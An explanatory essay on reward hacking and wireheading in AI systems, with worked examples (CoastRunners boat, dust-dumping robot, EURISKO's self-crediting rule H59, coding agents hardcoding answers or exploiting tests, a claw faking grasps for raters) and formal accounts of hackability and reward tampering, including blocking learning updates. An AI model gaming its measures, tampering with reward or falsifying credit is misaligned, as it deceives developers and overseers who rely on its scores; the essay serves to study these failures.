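# Reward hacking and wireheading in AI systems, and how they differ from market behaviour

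## Rewards, measures and the systems that pursue them

Reward hacking and wireheading are two ways for an AI system to get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A system reward hacks when it exploits a weakness in the measure its designers chose, and wireheads when it bypasses that measure and sets its own score. One claimed difference between AI and markets is that an AI can reward hack or wirehead, but a market economy can do neither. A market economy here means many people and firms trading at prices that no one of them sets for the whole.

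Whether that claim is true depends a good deal on what the words mean. "Reward", "agent" and "optimiser" have narrower senses in machine learning than in ordinary speech, and it is easy to reach a conclusion about economies by switching between the two senses. "Reward" causes the most confusion, because in ordinary speech it suggests something pleasant, while in machine learning it is a number that a training program reads.

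### A cleaning robot and its score

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each unit of dust that enters its bin. A register in its memory holds the running total, and the program that trains the robot reads the register at the end of each shift. The room has 10 units of dust on the floor, and the robot has time to pass over the floor six times per shift. The owners want the floor to become clean and stay clean.

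The robot could make one pass, collect the 10 units and stop. It could also keep tipping the dust back onto the floor and collecting it again until the shift ends, earning 6 × 10 = 60 points. Or, if it can access its own memory, it could leave the dust alone and write 1,000,000 into the register.

| What the robot does | Number in the register | The floor | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleans once and stops | 10 | Clean after the first pass | What the owners wanted |
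| Dumps and re-collects the same dust | 60 | Dirty for much of the shift | Reward hacking |
| Writes to the register | 1,000,000 | As dirty as before | Wireheading |

The dumping trick appears in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), where they warned that "you often get what you ask for." They wrote that a clever agent rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Agents* (2022) describe the same trick with an agent that gets one point per square cleaned. They also include the question of whether a large penalty for dumping would fix the problem.

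### Agents, optimisers and measures

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Russell and Norvig count anything that perceives through sensors and acts through effectors, even a clock, which they offer as a degenerate case. They add that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and it may be written by a person or produced by a training process. The University of Washington slides give a complete policy for a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

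An optimiser is a process that searches for the option that scores highest on a measure. The two-square vacuum cleaner is an agent but not an optimiser, since it never compares options. A program that tries thousands of vacuum-cleaner policies and keeps the one that collects the most dust is an optimiser, though it does no cleaning itself. Some systems are both, like a chess program that searches through possible moves before playing one. The difference matters for economies, because a process can search hard for high scores on a measure without being an agent.

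The intended objective is what the designers wanted, which they can rarely write down as a formula. Russell and Norvig remark that you really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. Designers therefore use a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for the intended objective. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\*(x, y) for the true, unobserved value of an output y in a situation x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. They consider a proxy faulty when it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. The size of the scores doesn't matter, so awarding 3 points per unit of dust instead of 1 would make the proxy no better or worse. The robot's proxy is faulty because its owners would much prefer one clean pass to a day of dumping, but the dust count gives dumping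 60 points and the clean pass 10.

The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what the agent did or brought about, here one point per unit of dust. The reward signal is the number that reaches the learning process, whatever produced it. The two usually agree, even when the robot dumps its dust. In that case, 60 units did enter the bin, the rule gives 60 and the register holds 60. They differ when the robot writes to the register, because the rule gives 0 for an untouched floor but the training program reads 1,000,000.

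It also matters that the training program reads that register and not a copy of it. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris consider an AI that changes the reward number in its log files without changing the reward that training uses. Training would not strengthen that habit.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when high reward followed them. The agent observes its situation, and its policy picks an action, usually with some randomness. The action changes the situation and produces a reward, which is a number that sometimes arrives at once and sometimes only after many more actions. The training program then adjusts the policy so that actions that preceded a high reward become more probable in similar situations and those that preceded a low reward become less probable, and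 the process repeats. Nobody tells the agent what the right action was, so it has to find good actions by trying them.

Training pushes up the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Policy-gradient methods, which include most of those now used for language models, adjust the policy directly. When an action leads to a better return than average, the training program shifts the policy's parameters to make that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the difference. When the return is worse than average, it shifts them in the opposite direction.

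Suppose that halfway through training, the robot stops after one pass in 99 shifts out of 100 and, more or less by accident, spends the other shift dumping. Its average score is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 60 = 10.5. The dumping shift beats that average by 49.5, so training pushes the robot strongly towards what it did in that shift. An ordinary shift falls short by 0.5, so training pushes the robot slightly away from stopping. These updates depend only on the scores, not on how clean the floor is. As dumping becomes more common, the average climbs towards 60, and a single clean pass falls further below it.

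The million points in the register do not reinforce any behaviour either, unless the robot happens to write there during training and receives them.

Language models go through the same loop, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, then train it on examples of good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single number for the whole response. Developers usually set γ to 1, so the reward isn't discounted for longer responses. The training program has to divide the credit for this single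 reward among what may be thousands of tokens, with no sure way to tell which of them contributed to it.

### Where the number comes from

The robot's number comes from a dust counter. There is no such counter for an essay or a medical explanation, so a scorer, which can be a program, a model or a person, has to grade the work. Yang and colleagues sort the sources of reward for language models into three groups.

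In the most common approach, developers train a reward model on human ratings. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred responses higher scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. A response that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. Once trained, the reward model scores responses that no person has rated, so the language model's reward is a prediction of human approval. Wang and colleagues point out that an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise the score by itself if it consistently won approval in the ratings.

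A language model can also act as the judge directly, often with a rubric. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the method, the rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, the judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one number. This extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the judge. The rubric can also be flawed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which judges using the rubric preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while judges without the rubric preferred the model it started from. The disagreement persisted with a better judge, which suggests that the criteria had left out something that mattered to overall quality.

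For mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic check, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against a test suite. Flattery doesn't affect these checks, so the rewards are probably more robust in that respect, but they are narrow. Wang and colleagues note that a checker that tests only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same reward. Tests can also be wrong. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that aimed only to pass the correct tests would earn less than one that also satisfied the erroneous tests.

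### Shaped by reward, or seeking it

Saying that a robot trained this way "wants" points is often imprecise and sometimes false.

Two robots can earn identical scores in training while following different policies. The first robot's policy amounts to "if there is dust ahead, collect it". The second predicts which action will bring the highest score and takes it. Both collect dust when that is the best available way to score. If both can access the register, the first keeps collecting dust, because nothing in its policy refers to the score, but the second writes 1,000,000 to the register. Reward shaped both policies, but only the second robot is reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward.

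Turner (2022) proposes much the same test in *Reward is not the optimization target*. An agent counts as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get the reward and leave the task unfinished over finishing the task for no reward. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to it, mostly those for spotting and grabbing trash. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward and still have no tendency to press it.

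Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, because training selects equally hard for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness but did not produce organisms that optimise for it. Turner seems right that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but researchers still dispute how often training produces reward-seeking systems in practice.

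An agent's score reveals little about what the agent is pursuing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the real case of an agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, but its training record looked like that of an agent that sought the coin, and presumably also like that of one that sought reward.

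Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, and hold that neither implies the other. A coding model may reward hack out of a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. A reward-seeking model may do good work as long as it expects good work to score best.

Markets raise the same issue. Loss-making bakeries close whether or not their owners think about profit, so profit shapes an economy whether or not the economy as a whole has a goal. The dumping robot didn't need a goal either, only an optimiser, a faulty proxy and enough trials. So even if an economy wants nothing, it might still exploit a measure. Its lack of wants would be a stronger reason to doubt that it could wirehead, at least in the way an agent does when it never stumbled on the register in training, because an agent that goes to the register on purpose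 must have some representation of its own score and act on it.

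## Reward hacking: exploiting the measure

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with the score as its reward because researchers assumed the score would reflect how well it raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

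The boat hit the targets, and the game counted them correctly. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, in which the agent scores high on the proxy reward but fails the intended objective, while the measuring process stays intact.

The scoring rule isn't obviously bad on its own either. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. So a designer has to check the reward together with the environment. The collection also includes a case similar to the robot that dumps its own dust. Researchers rewarded agents in the game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

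Earlier in 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues had described reward hacks in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as solutions that are "valid in some literal sense but don't meet the designer's intent". A robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes might close its eyes. They argued that such failures have general causes and are not just careless mistakes by individual designers. An agent often sees only part of the world, so its reward can depend only on what it sees. A complicated system is likely to have bugs, and to the agent a bug is part of how the environment works. Feedback can also distort a measure. If an ad system shows popular ads in larger type, those ads attract more clicks because of the type, and clicks become a worse guide to which ads are useful. Amodei and colleagues also counted tampering with the sensor that keeps the score as reward hacking, whereas under the narrow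 sense of the term it is wireheading.

Designers sometimes know that their proxy is poor and use it anyway. Winning the dungeon game NetHack is so rare that rewarding only wins would teach an agent nothing, so researchers train agents on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

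### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return, and unhackable otherwise.

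Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. One possible proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Another gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen.

| What the robot cleans | True return | Attic proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
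| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Under the attic proxy, a robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers its true return from 2 to 1. That one switch is enough to make the proxy hackable. With the attic-and-bedroom proxy, no switch raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, either among these three policies or among all eight combinations of rooms. This proxy gives equal scores to some policies that the owner would rank differently, but these ties don't make it hackable.

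Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes safe, but it is hard to tell when. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy is safe in this case, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen, while the owner would rather have the kitchen (3 against 2.5).

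### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The attic-and-bedroom proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with probability 0.5. Its expected proxy return is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and its expected true return is 1.5. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and the kitchen with probability 0.3, leaving the bedroom at 0.5, the proxy return rises to 1.1 and the true return falls to 1.4. A robot that either cleans a room or leaves it can't raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If it cleans the attic instead of the kitchen, the proxy return rises but the true return stays the same.

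The same thing happens in general because expected return is linear in how often each situation and action occurs:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less if there is a discount factor. The F values are like quantities of goods, and the rewards are like their prices. If two rewards put different relative prices on the goods, some small exchange raises the total under one reward and lowers it under the other. An agent that can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction can make that exchange. This is ruled out only if the two rewards agree about every exchange the environment allows, in which case they rank all policies alike.

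Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two rewards that never conflict on it must rank all its policies alike, unless one of the rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same value. Containing an open set means roughly that the set includes some policy together with every slight variation on it. The result applies to the set of all randomised policies. It also applies to the set of policies whose proxy return is within some fixed margin of the best possible, so considering only agents that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

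The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the policies in a finite environment that never act at random. If at least two of the policies differ in their F values, every true reward has a proxy that never conflicts with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward and stops where a pair of policies ties, just before their order would reverse. In the house example, this is like lowering the kitchen's points from 1. At 0, cleaning the kitchen makes no difference to the score, which gives the attic-and-bedroom proxy from the table. Below 0, the proxy would penalise cleaning the kitchen, which conflicts with what the owner wants.

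People who train neural networks can take little reassurance from the finite case, because training makes small changes in probabilities, which is much closer to the continuous case than to choosing from a short list of policies.

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not whether training would find it. Skalse and colleagues are clear that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition is also symmetric, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Training away from that policy is not a practical concern, because no dishwashing robot would have found it in the first place. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies in nine settings and got reward hacking in five. Calling a proxy "hackable" is therefore a very weak criticism, and it applies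 to nearly every proxy that anyone has found useful.

### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that picks out the cases people worry about. They thought it should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising that would ruin performance, but hardly anyone would call it reward hacking. They also thought the definition should set a threshold for how badly an agent has to do, since merely falling short of the ideal isn't hacking.

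One definition of reward hacking starts with a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour that the designer had in mind or that produced the training data. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

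One of their test cases is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when trained on average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which raised the average by letting highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true return was about −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 after training on the proxy, compared with −930 for a policy trained on the true reward. Proxy training also lowered the true return below the base policy's in their other four settings, including a simulated insulin pump and a language model.

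Their definition comes with a guarantee. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true return over the base policy is at least

(1/r) × (improvement in proxy return − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. Take r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 2. If χ² is 4, the true return must improve by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is 25, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. So a high score deserves less trust the stranger the behaviour that earned it.

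The weak point is the choice of base policy, which can change whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking. The circling boat is clearly reward hacking compared with human players, who mostly finish the race, but it may not be compared with a boat that steers at random and never finishes either. The choice is probably obvious for most engineering purposes, since people usually know what behaviour they had in mind when they wrote the reward, but it's less obvious for systems that nobody designed.

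### Goodhart's law and its variants

The idea that measures fail under pressure is older than reinforcement learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. People now usually quote a looser version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens.

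In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores 10 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 5 points above average on the goal. Picking the highest scorer is still the best available choice, but the score will on average overstate how good that candidate is.

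In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. For example, a wind gauge may track wind damage well until the wind exceeds what the gauge can handle. The boat seems to be another example, because points track progress only in the ways people normally play, and human players rarely if ever circle a lagoon for the whole race.

The causal variant occurs when someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

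The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred and killed cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification, arguing that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection also applies to reward hacking. If errors from ordinary noise counted as reward hacking, every decision made with imperfect information would be a hack. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold avoids this by excluding noisy choices that still beat the base policy.

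The harm from over-optimising a measure depends partly on the size of the measure's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies. Roughly, the top-scoring options are still mostly good if huge errors are rare enough, but when such errors are common, the top scorers are mostly the options that have them.

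### Hard cases

A surprising solution can be a hack or a legitimate way to do the task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give an example of each. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some players suspected an operator error, but it helped AlphaGo win. In another experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues write that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to distinguish them.

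The AlphaGo and Lego cases seem easy to tell apart if one asks about the outcome the designers wanted, not the method they expected. AlphaGo won, as its designers wanted, but the Lego researchers didn't get the stack they wanted. It is harder to judge cases where the designers never settled what they wanted. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. The circuit would presumably fail in another room, so whether it was a hack depends on whether anyone wanted it to work there, and perhaps nobody had thought about it.

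"Exploiting" a measure suggests that the score helps to explain the behaviour. A coding model can also score high and fail the objective by making an unintended mistake that the tests happen to miss. This fits the definition literally, but if the model would have made the same mistake whatever the tests were, it passed by luck rather than by exploiting them. If training reinforced the mistake because it passed, however, the training process exploited the tests, even though the model didn't plan to.

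This distinction can be hard to draw from the outside. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two AI judges to decide which runs were reward hacking. On two types of task where the shortcut was leaked data, the judges agreed about 97% of the time. On a third type, where the data held no real signal to find, they agreed 86% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. In all 41 cases of this third type that both judges called hacks, the verdict rested on how the agent had behaved during the run, not on anything directly visible in its code.

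Sometimes the task itself is broken. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of 154 hard programming problems, contains nine in which the tests contradict the problem statement or accept only one of several valid answers. In some of these, the expected answer is arbitrary, so an agent can hardly pass without hardcoding the answers or changing the tests. Reward hacking was much more common on these nine problems than on the rest. Hardcoding still fits the definition, since the agent gets the score without solving the problem, but a high rate of it on such tasks reflects the tests as much as the agent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using some AI judges to look for broken tasks and grading failures, and others to check whether successful solutions exploited gaps in the tests.

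Looking up an answer is harder to classify, because the answer may be correct. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies tasks in which an agent must fix a real bug in an old version of a program and is rewarded for passing hidden tests. Developers usually build these tasks by copying a project and reverting it to a point before the fix. If the copy still contains the later history, the agent can find the real fix there. An agent that uses this fix passes the tests because the bug is fixed.

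In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), experimenters gave agents a written policy that defines reward hacking as getting a passing score "without implementing a correct, general solution". The policy also counts any approach that would fail in a different evaluation environment. The copied fix is a correct, general solution, but copying would fail wherever the history is missing. Looking up the fix is fine, and possibly ideal, for a user who wants a working program, but it's a hack for a developer who wants to train or measure the ability to fix bugs. The Beam developers want to train or measure that ability, and they remove the later history from their tasks.

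Whether flattery counts as reward hacking depends on what the developers wanted, not on whether the raters were deceived. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a simulated claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. Those raters would have changed their verdict if they had seen the scene from the side. By contrast, a person who enjoys flattery may recognise it and still give it a high rating. The flattery is reward hacking if the developers wanted accurate and useful answers and used ratings to stand in for them. If they wanted only high ratings, the model did what they wanted, even if the result was bad for the user.

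*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two different things. The first is exploiting a flawed training reward in ways the developer didn't intend, such as by flattering users. The second is cheating on a task described in the prompt, in ways the user didn't intend. A model can cheat on tasks even if no flawed reward ever reinforced cheating, for instance after training on documents about reward hacking. The two often occur together, but evidence of one doesn't prove the other.

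### Whether the definition needs a designer

None of these definitions requires the agent to intend anything. The boat, for example, had no concept of the race it was supposed to run. The definitions do depend on what the designer intended, which is central to the comparison with markets because no one designed a market economy as a whole.

Skalse and colleagues' definition uses two rewards and makes no reference to a designer. Because it is symmetric, it doesn't determine which reward is the true one. It does require a second standard, separate from the measure being optimised. In AI that standard is usually the designer's intention, but it could be something else, such as the welfare of the people affected.

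If a measure can be hacked only with respect to a designer's intention, then by definition a market economy can't reward hack, however it behaves. Allowing any second standard makes the opposite conclusion just as easy to reach, because by Skalse and colleagues' theorem almost any two standards conflict somewhere. Profit would then be hackable with respect to human welfare, but also with respect to something as arbitrary as the number of trees in Norway.

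Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suggests a middle course. They speak of the designer's intent, but their formal conditions use only a measure, a standard, and a base policy under which the two are correlated, so the conditions could hold for a measure that no one chose. Correlation alone is too loose a test, since many things are correlated by accident. It seems reasonable to add that someone must rely on the measure as a sign of the standard, as people do when they take a firm's profit as evidence that it serves its customers. On that reading, reward hacking requires people who rely on a measure and a process that selects for it, but not a designer. Whether markets make profit diverge from welfare in this way is then an empirical question.

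## Wireheading: acting on the reward signal itself

An agent that wireheads can set its score directly, without hitting real targets as the circling boat had to. The "wire" originally referred to an electrode in a rat's brain.

### Rats, electrodes and science fiction

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was giving a rat short bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999). To test whether the current worked as a reward, Olds and Milner let rats switch it on themselves (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, 1954).

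NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. For three hours, pressing a lever sent current to the electrode, and for the next 30 minutes the lever did nothing. The researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, in the middle of the brain, pressed in 75% to 92% of the intervals while the lever worked and in 6% to 21% after it stopped. Electrodes in some other places made no difference, and in a few places the rats avoided the current.

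Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported stronger effects in later experiments. Rats in a box with a dead pedal pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it stood in front of the only opening, and then about five times an hour or less. When each press delivered up to half a second of current to the brain, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and the rate reached 7,000 an hour with the electrode in the most effective place. To reach the current, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet, and they tolerated far stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

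Direct access to a reward didn't always give the animals an endless appetite for it. The common story that they pressed until they collapsed seems right only for some electrode positions. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did press for as long as they physically could, but a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day when it had access for one hour, and still only 1,000 times when it had access for all 24.

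Larry Niven turned the experiment into a human addiction in his science fiction. His "wireheads" feed a small current into the pleasure centre of their own brains and lose interest in most other things. The hero of *The Ringworld Engineers* (1979) is one when the novel begins. AI researchers borrowed the word for machines that raise their own reward without doing the task.

### A rule that signed other rules' work

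EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had already done something similar by the early 1980s. It searched for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields ranging from number theory to chip design. For each concept and rule, it stored a number called Worth and a record of who or what had created it. Worth could rise towards a maximum of 1,000 as a concept proved useful, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. At first, all the creator records listed Lenat's name, but the names of EURISKO's own rules gradually took over.

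Lenat (1983) describes H59, one of the first rules that the program EURISKO produced. It quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what made the rule so good. Closer monitoring showed that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth.

The same program also found more ordinary loopholes. Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game in which a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. This exploited the rules of the game, but Lenat wanted that because he was trying to win the tournament. Unlike H59, it did not falsify the program's own records.

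H59 tampered with the inputs to a score. It corrupted the record of credit from which EURISKO calculated Worth, and apparently didn't write 999 into its own Worth directly. This required no plan. EURISKO generated many rules and favoured those with high Worth, so a rule that credited itself with other rules' best work was likely to do well.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

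### From the floor to the learning update

The cleaning robot's sensor turns part of the floor's state into a reading, and the reward function turns that reading into a number. The number reaches the training program through the register, and the program uses it to update the policy, which changes the robot's behaviour. The robot might interfere at any of these steps, and *Clarifying wireheading terminology* names four kinds of interference.

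| Step | What the robot might do | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of the floor | Tip the dust out and collect it again | Reward hacking |
| Sensor reading | Shake the dust counter so that it registers dust that isn't there | Input tampering |
| Reward function | Change the rule from 1 point per unit of dust to 1,000 | Reward function tampering |
| Reward signal | Write 1,000,000 into the register | Wireheading |
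| Learning update | Stop the training program from changing its policy | No settled name |

Input tampering, reward function tampering and wireheading are all forms of reward tampering. Blocking the learning update is different because it leaves the reward unchanged. A robot that blocked the update would keep behaving the same way whatever reward it received. Researchers sometimes call it "gradient hacking" when a model steers its own updates.

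An agent can reward hack even if it is completely separate from the machinery that scores it, but it can change its reward function or reward signal only if these are part of the world it acts on. In practice, the separation may be weaker than it looks. For example, some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a capable agent could potentially use this bug to set its score just by playing the game.

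When a reward function is learned from people, an agent can also tamper with its reward by interfering with the process that trains or corrects that function. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that keeps its reward at the maximum.

### Diagrams of the incentive to tamper

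Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse tampering. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the reward it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can affect another, while a dotted arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides. The agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. So the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

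In the usual diagram, the path runs from action to state to reward. A robot collects dust, which changes the floor and raises the reward. If the agent can also change the rule that sets the reward, the diagram needs another circle for that rule at each moment. The observed reward is then R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the rule at time t. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Θ\* is the intended rule. A second path now runs from action to rule to reward, without passing through the state that the user cares about.

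Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two numbers determine the reward:

observed reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the game starts with a rule that wrongly rewards rocks. The game corrects the rule if the agent visits the user's square. Two other squares let the agent flip the values between −1 and +1. An agent that cares only about observed reward does best by setting both values to +1 and delivering everything to the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0. Walking around the user to avoid the correction also counts as tampering, even though the agent then leaves the values unchanged.

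Showing input tampering in the diagram requires a different extra circle, for the relation between the world and what the sensor shows. The agent's action changes this relation, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. In a second version of the game, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, like taping small pictures to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. But if the agent relies on the same camera as the reward function, it also blinds itself. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this drawback, which strengthens the agent's incentive to tamper.

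These diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the rule already gave the maximum reward in every state, an agent would gain nothing by changing it. Whether an agent would follow a path that does increase its reward depends on how it makes decisions.

A diagram can't show what counts as tampering unless someone identifies which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers took for granted. Without those labels, stepping on the square that flips a number looks the same as any other move in the game.

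### The delusion function

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the effect of tampering into one short formula:

r = d(ř).

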